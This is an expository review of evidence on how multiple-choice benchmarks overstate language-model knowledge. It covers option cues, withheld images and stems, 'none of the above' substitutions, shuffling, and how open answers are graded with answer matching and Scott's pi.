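A model that answers correctly with the stem hidden may still be using knowledge of the subject to infer the question. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) kept the stem but asked about a fictional organ, the Glianorex, so that models had no knowledge of the subject to draw on. A physician invented the organ and wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words. The two models then used the textbooks to write 488 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, and translated them into French.

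A range of models, tested without the textbooks, averaged 63.8% on the questions. Two physicians each scored 27% on a sample of 100 English questions, about what blind guessing would give. They had rated the quality of the questions at nearly 7 out of 7.

Griot and colleagues attribute the models' scores to pattern recognition and test-taking strategies. They tested another model, DeepSeek-V3, in more detail, and it scored 70.1% on the full questions and 46.5% on the options alone. Its written reasoning sometimes favoured highly specific answers, or the option that most resembled a typical correct exam answer. The reasoning also included made-up facts about the Glianorex and assumptions from real medicine, such as that genetic risk factors for real autoimmune diseases would apply to an invented one. The options it chose did not differ significantly in length from the others.

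These results leave three possible explanations: cues in the options, regularities that come from having models write the questions, and sensible inference from the text. DeepSeek-V3's scores give a first estimate of how much the cues contribute. It scored 21.5 points above chance with the options alone, and another 23.6 points higher when it also had the question stem. So it achieved nearly half of its advantage over random guessing without reading the question.

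The models could have inferred some answers from the stem. If a patient's immune system is attacking the Glianorex, a drug that suppresses the immune system is a reasonable guess. But the physicians could have drawn the same inferences, and they did no better than chance. With 100 questions, luck could easily move a score by nine points in either direction, but that is much less than the gap between chance and 64%. However, the physicians reported that they resorted to guessing because the questions relied so heavily on invented terms, so their scores may underestimate what a more persistent doctor could work out.

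Much of the result probably comes from models having written the questions. DeepSeek-V3 scored 46.5% on these options without any special training, whereas Chandak's specially trained classifier scored 39% on MMLU, whose questions come mostly from human examinations. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the tested models, had written more than half of the questions. Using two models as writers guards against patterns specific to one model, but not against patterns common to both. The study had no human-written questions about the Glianorex, so it can't separate this effect from ordinary test-taking skill.

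For the same reason, 64% does not estimate what a model with no medical knowledge would score on MedQA, where the questions come from real and mock examinations. The study shows only that examination-style questions can pass expert review and still be answerable by models that have never encountered the facts.

Two small models with extra medical training, which included many multiple-choice questions, beat the model they were based on when answering the English Glianorex questions. That training can't have taught them anything about the organ, so it must have helped in some other way, such as by improving how they handle medical language or the question format. Griot and colleagues also found that models with higher MedQA scores tended to do better on the Glianorex questions, with MedQA scores explaining about 60% of the variation. They suggest that some progress on medical benchmarks may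 come from better pattern recognition. That is possible, but the correlation isn't strong evidence for it, because stronger models do better on most tests.

### Image questions with the image withheld

Some medical questions ask about an X-ray, a scan or a photograph, and evaluators can withhold the picture instead of the stem. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this with six models in *The Illusion of Readiness*, which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*.

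In the preprint, GPT-5 scored 80.9% on image questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and 67.6% without the images. On questions from *JAMA*, its score fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%. The text of a case often contains enough information for a diagnosis, so a model can legitimately answer some of these questions without the image. A high score on such a set is therefore weak evidence that a model can read medical images.

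A stricter test used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Many had stems as short as "What is the diagnosis?" With five options, random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% |

GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer. Refusing most accurately reflected what it could know, but it scored lower than blind guessing would have. The prompt discouraged refusals by telling models to reply only with an option. The other models' scores are therefore good evidence that they can guess well, but not that they would make a confident diagnosis from a missing image in an ordinary conversation.

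Gu and colleagues then replaced the distractors with irrelevant options from other questions. When they replaced all four, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%. With the image, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, as expected when the wrong answers are easy to rule out. The fall suggests that GPT-5 had not just been choosing the most common-sounding diagnosis, since the correct answer was still on the list. Its accuracy without the image depended on the original set of options. Those options may have indicated what kind of case the image showed, or the model may have seen the published question during training and recognised it from its options. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

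The researchers also replaced one distractor with "Unknown", the honest choice without an image. GPT-5's accuracy rose by about five points, roughly the gain to expect if the model ruled out "Unknown" and guessed among the other options.

GPT-5 is the newest model in both this test and the choices-only experiments. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so the exact figures may no longer hold. However, larger models tended to have higher choices-only accuracy in *Artifacts or Abduction*, so there is little reason to think that greater capability alone removes the effect.

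### Whether models use the cues when they can read the question

All of these experiments withhold something a model would normally have. A model that can guess well without the question may still use the question when it is included. Balepur and Rudinger (2024) make this argument and test it in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*

Researchers searched six sets of commonsense questions and found 820 questions that could be paired so that both questions in a pair share the same two options but have different correct answers. For example, "the sun" might answer one question and "the rain" the other. A model that looks only at the options has to choose the same one both times, so it gets one of the two right and scores 50%, however strong the cues in the options are.

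Any models that owed their high rank on the original questions to cues should have ranked lower on the paired ones, but none of the 12 models dropped much. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of models keep their order, was 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the prompt, which means about 62 or 63 of the 66 pairs kept their order.

This is good evidence that cues did not determine the ranking of those models on those questions. It is weaker evidence about the scores themselves, because cues that added ten points to every model's score would leave the ranking unchanged. The models were also all open models from 2024 or earlier, and the questions covered everyday knowledge and had only two options. Balepur and Rudinger expect the result to hold for sets such as MMLU, where choices-only accuracy is lower, but did not test this.

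The entropy question from MMLU-Pro is a small example in their favour. The option marked correct is the only one without a unit, which is an obvious cue. When Chandak and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B the full question, the model missed this cue. It mistakenly calculated the entropy change of the gas alone, got 2.88 J/K and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K.

Another experiment in *The Illusion of Readiness* resembles the paired questions. For 40 questions, the researchers kept the text and options but swapped the image for one that made a distractor correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. A model that ignored the image could not have scored well on both versions, so GPT-5 was clearly using the image. But the large fall may mean it also relied on learned associations between the text, the original image and the key. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may also have been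 harder to interpret.

Choices-only accuracy therefore shows that the options contain information about the correct answer and that a particular model can find some of it, but not how many of the model's ordinary answers depend on that information. Subtracting choices-only accuracy from the ordinary score would be wrong, because a model may know the answer to a question that it could also have guessed from the options.

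The formula for guessing gives a better estimate when 1/k, the success rate of blind guesses, is replaced by the success rate of guesses that use cues in the options. On MMLU-Pro, the trained classifier's 41% can serve as a high value for that rate, assuming the cues work equally well on the questions a model has to guess. A model that can answer 30% of the questions without guessing would then score 59%, compared with 37% if its other answers were blind guesses. One that can answer 80% would score 88% instead of 82%. Cues therefore help weak models most, as Newble and colleagues found with human candidates.

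Results from SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, fit this pattern. Without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored nearly as well when given only the answer options as when given the full questions, so the options may account for most of their scores. The gap between options-only and full-question scores widened noticeably when the models could reason first.

The possible inflation is smaller for the strongest models but still matters. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. That would correspond to answering 89% of the questions from knowledge if it guessed blindly on the rest, and 83% if it exploited the options as well as the trained classifier did.

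## How models use the options while they reason

Hiding the question measures how well a model can answer from the options alone. In an ordinary test, the model sees both, so it can combine the options with its knowledge of the subject. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, have the most opportunity to do this.

### One question, five routes to the answer

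In a chemistry test, for example, a model might have to choose the pH of a 0.10 mol/L solution of a weak acid with a dissociation constant of 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ from the options 1.0, 3.0, 5.0 and 9.0.

The dissociation constant K measures how readily the acid releases hydrogen ions. If C is the concentration of the acid and h is the concentration of hydrogen ions, then K is approximately h²/C. This gives h = √(10⁻⁵ × 0.10) = 10⁻³, and since pH is −log₁₀ h, the answer is 3.0. A model can reach that option in at least five ways.

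| Route | What the model does | Its answer without options |
|---|---|---|
| Solve and match | Calculates 3.0 and finds it in the list | 3.0 |
| Pick the nearest | Misreads the concentration as 0.01, calculates 3.5 and picks 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Eliminate | Rules out 9.0 (not acidic) and 1.0 (only a strong acid would reach it), then guesses between 3.0 and 5.0 | A vague "mildly acidic" |
| Test each option | Converts each pH back to h and works out h²/C, which is 10⁻⁹ for 5.0 and 10⁻⁵ for 3.0 | 3.0, if it can also solve the equation |
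| Retry | Forgets the square root, calculates 6.0, can't find it in the list, rechecks the work and gets 3.0 | 6.0 |

Most of these ways of reaching the answer require some knowledge of chemistry. Testing each option requires the equation, although checking an answer is easier than finding one. A model that retries has the right method and only made a slip. But it retried because 6.0 was not among the options, and it would not have that clue if a chemist asked the question without options.

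A model's written reasoning gives some indication of how it reached its answer, which the letter alone doesn't show. Balepur and colleagues read the reasoning of three models on school science questions shown in full. The models used some of the same strategies as when the question was hidden, such as eliminating options, but they normally used shallow cues as a check after solving the question. In a question about a turtle's speed, for example, one model remarked that some of the options were "too fast". These questions were easy, and the models may rely more on the options when they can't solve a question directly.

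Options can also make models reason worse. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes an experiment on stories about what characters believe about each other's beliefs. Removing the options substantially improved the reasoning models' results. With options, these models often gave up on step-by-step deduction and looked for reasons to justify one of the choices. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, however, removing the options lowered the score from 55.7% to 51.0%.

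### Measuring the gain from options

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) report the most thorough experiment on this question. They tested 27 models, from Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, on 15 question sets that included MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, MedMCQA and several mathematics sets. They varied what they showed each model and when it could reason.

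| Condition | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Options only | The model reasons about the options without the question |
| Question and options | The model reasons with both in view |
| Question only | The model reasons and writes its own answer |
| Options afterwards | The model reasons about the question alone, then sees the options and picks one |
| "None" versions | As above, but "No other option is correct" replaces one of the options |

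To measure how much the options help, they defined exploitation, E. If A is a model's accuracy with options, F its accuracy on the same questions asked openly, and k the number of options, then:

E = (A − 1/k) − F × (k − 1)/k

Rearranging gives E = A − [F + (1 − F)/k]. The bracketed part is the guessing formula, with open accuracy, F, used as the share of questions the model knows. E is therefore the accuracy that remains after subtracting the share of questions the model answers correctly without options and what it would gain by guessing at random on the rest.

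Suppose a model scores 90% with four options and 60% without them. If it knew the answers to 60% of the questions and guessed blindly on the rest, it would score 70% with the options. Its actual score is 20 percentage points higher, so E = (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20.

All models above roughly 50 billion parameters, except o3 if it belongs in that group, scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they could see the options while reasoning than when they had to produce the answer themselves. o3 answered 77.34% of the open questions correctly, so it can't have gained more than 23 points. Nearly every model also scored higher with the options than its accuracy on open questions plus blind guessing would give.

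Picking the nearest option explains only part of this gain. When reasoning models got a question right with options but wrong without them, the correct option was the one closest to their earlier wrong answer only about 23% of the time. The share was much higher for some models that do not reason by default, at 82% for Gemma 3 4B and 86% for Gemma 3 12B. Cues in the options alone don't explain the rest, since the best model given only the options scored just 13 points above chance. Most of the gain for reasoning models must come from using the question and the options together, by eliminating, testing or retrying. Some of it may be random variation, because reasoning models can give different answers to the same prompt.

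"Exploitation" is a slightly unfair name, because E counts a shallow trick and a sensible elimination equally. E also has a ceiling that depends on the model. Even a perfect score with options gives an E of only (1 − F)(k − 1)/k, which is 17 points for o3 with four options. The three highest values of E belonged to reasoning models with fewer than 14 billion parameters, partly because nearly all reasoning models scored above 90% with options and the weaker ones had more to gain from them. A low E in a strong model is therefore poor evidence that it ignores the options.

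The grading of the open answers is the weakest part of the experiment. A program checked whether two numbers agreed after rounding, or whether two formulas were algebraically equal. It could not recognise when two differently worded phrases meant the same thing, so Raman and colleagues kept only questions whose correct answer it could process, which favours calculations over diagnoses. Any correct answer that the program rejected also increased E. If the model in the example above had answered 70% of the open questions correctly and the program had missed a seventh of those answers, its true E would be 12.5 points instead of 20. However, a gap of similar size also appears in medicine, where *From Small to Large* (2026) reports an average drop of 31.3 points for 12 models when the options were removed.

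### Showing the options after the reasoning

It also matters when models see the options. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice accuracy remained a good proxy for performance on open-ended questions if models finished reasoning before they saw the options and then replied with a single letter. A model in this condition can still guess or pick the option nearest to its answer, but it can't test the options one by one or rework a calculation after seeing them.

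This remedy doesn't suit reasoning models, which reason again as soon as they see the options. Raman and colleagues avoided this with the Qwen3 models by switching off reasoning for the second step. Some models also made mistakes when matching their answer to a letter. After a correct open answer, Qwen2.5 32B picked the wrong option in 67.5% of cases, while the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 1.9%.

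Another way to separate the two steps is to give them to different models. *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities* (2025) uses one model to reason and a second to pick the option closest to the first model's conclusion. The second model is told not to solve the question again, which prevents retrying. But it must always pick an option, so if the first model concludes that a pH is 3.5 and the closest option is the correct answer, 3.0, the response is still marked correct.

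### Replacing the correct answer with "none of the above"

A simpler test keeps the usual format but replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. In the chemistry question, the options would be 1.0, 5.0, 9.0 and "none". A model that solves the question gets 3.0, which is not listed, and picks "none". The model that calculated 3.5 now picks 5.0, as does the one that only ruled out 1.0 and 9.0.

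*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a study in *JAMA Network Open*, applied this test to MedQA. The researchers sampled 100 questions, and a clinician confirmed that "None of the other answers" was correct in 68 of the altered versions. *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) describes an example in which a newborn has an inward-turning foot that usually corrects itself. The original answer is "Reassurance". When "None of the other answers" replaces it, the model has to reject every other option. Six models answered both versions of the questions, reasoning step by step each time.

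| Model | Original | With "none" as the key | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% | 83.82% | 8.82 |
| o3-mini | 95.59% | 79.41% | 16.18 |
| GPT-4o | 88.24% | 61.76% | 26.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.65% | 58.82% | 33.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.29% | 48.53% | 36.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.88% | 42.65% | 38.24 |

With only 68 questions, each drop could be off by about ten points in either direction, but the pattern is clear. The two reasoning models lost the least accuracy, which fits the idea that they more often work out an answer before choosing. Bedi and colleagues argue that accuracy should have stayed the same if the models had been reasoning, because the questions still required the same clinical reasoning. They conclude that the models rely on matching familiar patterns.

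### Whether rejecting every option is a harder task

Choosing "none" is a different task, though, from choosing a listed answer. To choose a listed answer, a model only needs to rate it above the others. To choose "none", it has to reject each of the others with confidence. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposed that models only compare the options with one another. That would explain the drop, but a model that works this way might still have learned the correct answer.

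People find these questions harder too. In a study by DiBattista and colleagues, students' average scores fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was correct. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites that result and reports falls of 30–50% for 28 models on MMLU. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. When "none of the above" replaced a wrong option instead, scores stayed close to normal, so the phrase itself didn't cause the falls.

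The fall in accuracy varied by subject, averaging 18% in college mathematics and 66% in business ethics. In mathematics, a model usually calculates an answer first and can detect that this answer is not among the options. In other subjects, the best remaining option may be partly right. Tam and colleagues give an example from biology, where removing "a fetus" leaves "an embryo", the previous stage of development, as a tempting answer. They tried to exclude such questions. Medical questions about the "most appropriate" next step can have the same problem, and Bedi's study relied on one clinician to catch them.

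Habit also affects which option a model chooses. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the correct option with "none of the others" in 13,346 MMLU questions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell from 66% to 9%. Blind guessing would have scored 25%, so the model was avoiding "none", perhaps because it is seldom the right answer in real examinations. On average, models lost 50% of their accuracy on a private set of university entrance questions and 57% on MMLU, so memorised questions can explain only a small part of the fall.

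Tam and colleagues showed that training can change this behavior. They trained Llama 3 8B on its own answers to questions with and without a "none" option. Its accuracy when "none" was correct rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its ordinary accuracy barely changed (63.2% to 63.6%). The training added no outside facts, so the original low score must have understated how much the model had already learned. But its accuracy when "none" was wrong fell from 64.1% to 54.7%, so part of the improvement came from choosing "none" more often.

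In a fairer version of the test, Raman and colleagues made "none" correct in one question in k, the rate expected by chance. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 picked "none" in 58% of the cases where it was correct, and 85% of its "none" answers were right. When a correct option was available, it wrongly picked "none" only 6% of the time. The model was therefore fairly good at recognising a missing answer, but it still picked a wrong option in many of the cases where "none" was correct.

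Recent models still have this weakness when the wrong options are plausible. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports tests of decision models, including GPT-6 Luna Decisions, on lists with every correct choice removed. The models picked "none of the above" 93–100% of the time when the wrong choices were drawn at random from elsewhere in the question set, but only 7–37% of the time on a set of European Court of Human Rights cases that came with its own wrong choices. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92% on 100 MedQA questions. When the correct option was removed and the prompt invited it to abstain, it still chose a wrong option 18% of the time. Most models in Bedi's study did much worse, though the invitation to abstain made this test easier.

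The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Bedi's. A large drop in accuracy shows that a model often chooses by comparing the listed options and will choose a wrong one when the right one is missing. It doesn't show that the model would fail to produce the right answer on its own.

### Reordering the options

Shuffling the options doesn't change the task, so it avoids that objection. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests covering 61 models, includes one run with the original order and two with shuffled options. Shuffling tended to hurt smaller models more, but it also affected some leading ones. On one small question set, Grok 4's best and worst runs differed by 11 points with shuffling and by 2 points when the order stayed fixed. For GPT-5.1, the gaps were 5 and 3 points, so most of its variation was ordinary randomness.

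Models vary widely in how sensitive they are to the order of the options. One medical model in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) changed its answer 59.1% of the time when their order changed. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92% on the same 100 MedQA questions with and without shuffling.

Models can be influenced by options they have in effect ruled out, not only by a preference for certain letters. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) describes a test with 20 options per question. The researchers left three serious candidates in place and shuffled only the other 17, to which the model gave almost no probability when it judged each one separately. Qwen3-8B still changed 15.3% of its answers, compared with 17.8% when all 20 options were shuffled. For the newer Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 6.0% and 11.0%.

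### Seven versions of the same medical question

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, combined several of these changes into one test. They took about 3,150 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU, and gave each one to 11 models in seven versions:

- the original question
- the correct option always in position D
- no letters beside the options
- Roman numerals instead of letters
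- an instruction to select all the wrong options
- "None of the provided options" in place of the correct answer
- an open question

They then calculated two measures of reliability. ReAcc is the share of questions a model gets right in all seven versions. ReCon is the share on which it gives the same answer in all seven, right or wrong. For the open version, a language model matched the free-text answer to one of the original options where possible.

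| Model | Average accuracy | ReAcc | ReCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% | 50.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 35.8% | 39.8% |
| MedGemma 4B | 52.1% | 3.3% | 6.2% |

Much of the gap between accuracy and ReAcc comes from the version in which "none" is the correct answer. GPT-5-mini scored only 64.1% on that version, and ReAcc can't be higher than the score on the hardest version, so its ReAcc of 58.0% is only about six points below the maximum possible. GPT-5-mini also got about 86% of the open questions right, so it could produce many answers that it failed to recognise as missing. This strongly supports the objection to the "none" test.

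Cocchieri and colleagues describe the seven versions as equivalent in meaning, which is true of the relabelled and reordered ones, but selecting every wrong option is a different task. They ran each version only once, so random variation accounts for some of the inconsistency. Extra medical training didn't make models more consistent. MedGemma 4B had higher average accuracy than the general model it came from (52.1% compared with 48.6%) but lower ReAcc (3.3% compared with 6.3%).

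### Rewriting the Polish medical examinations

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, made larger changes to a collection of 38,431 exam questions in Polish and English, each with five options. In some questions, the options combined several statements, such as "1, 3 and 4", and the researchers rewrote these so that the model had to list the true statements itself. In others, they removed options such as "answers C and D are correct" so that the model had to select both answers. In a third group, they replaced the correct answer with "None of the answers is correct", and they turned a fourth group into open questions. The changes covered 68% of the collection.

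In the first three groups, Qwen3.5-122B, the best of the 21 models, scored 77.3% on the original questions and 47.0% on the rewritten ones. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 67.1% to 22.9%. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because Lasik and colleagues found little sign that models had seen the questions in training, and the signs of exposure were no weaker for the 2026 papers than for those from 2015.

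These drops combine two effects, because the rewritten questions give fewer clues and are also harder. The original options listed the possible combinations of statements, so the model could sometimes find the correct answer after judging only one or two statements. Without those options, it has to judge every statement correctly. Qwen3.5-122B correctly answered 63.1% of the fourth group, the open questions. Those were different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that 47.0% underestimates how well the model would do when someone asks it a question without giving options.

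One model, MediPhi-Instruct, scored 3.8 points higher on the rewritten Polish questions than on the originals, because it strongly tended to choose "None of the answers is correct". That option was correct for every question in that group, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100%. Bedi's 68 questions have the same flaw.

Instructions also affected scores. When Lasik and colleagues removed a sample answer from the prompt and restricted the output to valid choices, Meditron3-70B's score on the unmodified examinations rose from 16.8% to 55.8%. The test procedure had therefore caused nearly half of that model's original errors.

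### What unstable answers reveal about correct ones

If a model changes its answer when only the order of the options changes, at most one of its answers is right, and its choice between them depended on something other than knowledge. A correct answer to such a question is partly luck and a poor guide to what the model would answer if someone asked the question without options.

The total score can hide this instability. Suppose a model wavers between two options on 20 of 100 questions and gets about half of them right in any order. Its score will barely change from one order to the next, but the ten or so questions it gets right by luck will. Instability therefore affects predictions about single questions more than it affects the overall percentage. Claude Opus 4.8 shows the same effect on a small scale, scoring 92% in both orders even though one answer went from right to wrong and another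 from wrong to right.

Stable answers deserve more trust, at least from strong models. Dividing ReAcc by ReCon gives a rough estimate of how often a model is right when all seven of its answers agree, which is 92% for GPT-5-mini. On the questions GPT-5-mini did not get right every time, it still answered about 63% of the versions correctly. MedGemma 4B's consistent answers were right only about 53% of the time, because a model can also be consistently wrong.

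## Turning multiple-choice questions into open ones and grading the answers

To measure how often a model answers correctly without listed options, an evaluator has to delete the options, remove or rewrite any questions that are underspecified without them, and find a reliable way to grade free-text answers.

### A question that converts and one that doesn't

Two MMLU-Pro questions whose options revealed the correct answer produce very different results without those options. A grader compares the model's answer with a stored correct answer, called the reference answer.

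| | Converts | Does not convert |
|---|---|---|
| Stem (shortened) | Half a mole of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. What is the total change in entropy? | What components typical of eukaryotic cells are missing from a bacterial cell? |
| Reference answer | 0 J/K | Nuclear membrane, histones, mitotic spindle, Golgi apparatus, mitochondria and endoplasmic reticulum |
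| A correct open answer | Zero | A nucleus, mitochondria, lysosomes and microtubules |
| Does it match the reference? | Yes | No |

The entropy question has one correct answer, a total change of zero. The gas gains nR ln 2 = 0.5 × 8.314 × 0.693 = 2.88 J/K, and its surroundings lose the same amount because the process is reversible. If a model reports only the gas's share, any grader with the reference answer can mark it wrong.

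The stem of the biology question doesn't specify how many components to list or in how much detail. A biologist could leave out histones and still be right. Two of the options marked wrong also list only structures that bacteria lack, such as lysosomes and peroxisomes, so the key is the most complete of three true answers.

### Filtering and rewriting

Evaluators usually have a language model screen out questions like the second one. The screening prompt in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* rejects stems with phrases such as "which of the following" or "except", and stems that ask which option "best describes" something. The filter for medical questions in *Med-R³* (2025) requires a unique best answer and rules out "least likely" questions. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to screen 4,958 multiple-choice questions, with instructions to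 remove those whose options refer to one another and those that ask for a false statement.

These filters leave room for judgement on the most common kind of medical question, which asks for the most likely diagnosis. The chlamydia question would probably pass the *Med-R³* filter, yet a doctor could argue for Mycoplasma genitalium.

Rewriting makes some multiple-choice questions usable as open ones. In *Calibrated?* (2026), a model rewrote the last sentence of each medical case as a stand-alone question, without hinting at the answer or adding new terms. This fixes the wording but doesn't add detail that the original question lacks. For the physics question about telling two quantum states apart, an evaluator would have to ask for the smallest energy difference that would work, and would need a new reference answer. That would be a different question, so its score would not be directly comparable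 with the original's.

Chandak and colleagues filtered MMLU-Pro in two steps. DeepSeek-V3 rated every question from 1 to 10 on whether a model could answer it without options, and about 5,500 of the 12,032 scored at least 8. The researchers then drew 800 of these, balanced across subjects, and two of them independently judged whether each question was specific enough and had only one correct answer. Both said yes for 493. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so they checked all of them by hand and kept 126.

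More than half of MMLU-Pro therefore failed the automatic filter alone. If the human check removed the same share of all 5,500 remaining questions, about 3,400 would be left, or 28% of the original set. Raman and colleagues kept 7,130 MMLU-Pro questions at the comparable stage, before dropping those their program couldn't grade. Evaluators don't agree on when a question is too underspecified to use.

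Filtering also changes the mix of subjects. It usually keeps questions with numerical answers, so the share of engineering, mathematics, physics and chemistry questions rises, while the share of law, psychology and history questions falls. An open-answer score on the remaining questions is therefore weak evidence of performance in law, psychology and history. It is also comparable only with the multiple-choice score on the same questions, not with the published score for the full set.

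Another way to avoid the problem is to start with questions that never had options. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) uses 26,598 flashcards that German medical students revise with, each with one blank to fill in.

### Six ways to grade an open answer

| Grader | What it receives | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
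| Exact match | The answer and the reference answer | Rejects synonyms, abbreviations and extra words |
| Symbolic or numeric check | The same, as formulas or numbers | Can't compare answers in words; depends on the rounding rule |
| Answer matching by a language model | The question, the answer and the reference answer | Needs a correct reference answer, and normally only one |
| Model judge without a reference answer | The question and the answer | Has to know the right answer itself |
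| Model judge with a rubric | The question, the answer and a list of criteria | Judges interpret the same criteria differently |
| Human experts | Any of the above, often with web search | Slow and expensive; experts disagree |

Exact match can fail badly, as Philipp's flashcards show. Five models filled in the blanks, and the researchers deliberately chose 3,800 cards so that on 3,040 of them no model's answer was identical to the reference. Exact match would give every model zero on those 3,040, but physicians accepted 59.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to them. Scores that count overlapping words have the same weakness, as *Medmarks* notes, because two phrases can mean the same thing and share few words.

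Numeric checks are reliable when the rule suits the question. Chandak and colleagues accepted a number if it differed from the reference by less than 1% of the average of the two. This rule accepts 2.89 when the reference is 2.88. But when both numbers are zero, as with a correct answer to the entropy question, the formula divides zero by zero, so a program has to handle that case separately.

In answer matching, a language model decides only whether the open answer means the same as the reference answer, which is usually much easier than solving the question. Chandak instructs the model not to judge whether the answer is true. The answer must contain at least as much information as the reference and may be more specific, so the answer "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", but not the reverse.

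The reference answer is usually the text of the correct option. An examiner wrote that text to fit a list, and a model may give the same answer in different words. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, acknowledges that a judge can mark such answers wrong and so exaggerate the gap between the two formats.

Answer matching is sometimes harder and less accurate than judging without a reference. If a question asks for any network of points that contains a loop, a program can check for the loop directly, but comparing the answer with one stored network would reject many correct answers.

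### Measuring agreement with Scott's pi

To test a grader, researchers compare its verdicts with trusted ones. The simple percentage of agreement is misleading when most answers are right, because a grader that accepts everything will agree most of the time. Scott's pi corrects for this. If Pₒ is the observed share of agreement and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, then:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)²

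Here m is the average of the two graders' acceptance rates. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose a trusted grader accepts 70 of 100 answers and rejects 30:

| Other grader | Accepts, of the 70 right answers | Accepts, of the 30 wrong answers | Agreement | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 70 | 30 | 70% | −0.18 |
| Lenient | 62 | 20 | 72% | 0.23 |
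| Careful | 66 | 2 | 94% | 0.86 |

For the careful grader, m is 0.69 (the average of 0.70 and 0.68), so Pₑ is 0.57 and π is (0.94 − 0.57)/(1 − 0.57) = 0.86. The lenient grader agrees nearly three-quarters of the time, which is little better than chance.

### How well answer matching works

Chandak and colleagues began with the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition math problems, because a program can check the answers reliably. They compared the program's grades for Qwen2.5-7B's open answers with several other ways of scoring the same model on the same problems.

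| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| The model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges open answers without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matches open answers to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matches open answers to the reference | 0.98 |

The low figure for multiple choice means that a correct letter was a poor guide to whether the model could solve that problem. Of the disagreements, 85% were problems that the model got right with options but not without them. Judging options separately produced an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its pi was only 0.43 because it was often wrong about which problems the model could solve.

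Giving DeepSeek-V3 the reference answer raised its score from 0.72 to 0.98. A tiny model with the reference also beat a very large one without it. These results are strong evidence for storing reference answers, at least for questions with a single answer.

The researchers had to grade the open-ended answers themselves. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B each answered 200 of the 800 MMLU-Pro questions and every GPQA Diamond question. Two researchers compared each response with the reference answer, using web searches and calculators. They spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro response and five minutes on each GPQA question, which had four responses to grade.

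On the subsets of 493 and 126 questions, the larger matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and small Qwen3 models came close. Judges without a reference answer did worse, and multiple choice usually did worse still. When DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini judged without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were accepting wrong answers.

The human graders checked whether each answer matched the reference, not whether it was true, and they weren't specialists in every subject. The subsets also exclude questions the graders found unclear, which are the hardest to grade. The result therefore supports using answer matching to grade short answers with one clear reference, but not to grade a page of medical advice.

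Without the answer options, models scored more than 20 points lower on the GPQA Diamond subset, and the best one tested scored about 60%. The models are from 2025, so that score is out of date, but the drop shows that a nearly saturated question set can become difficult again without new questions.

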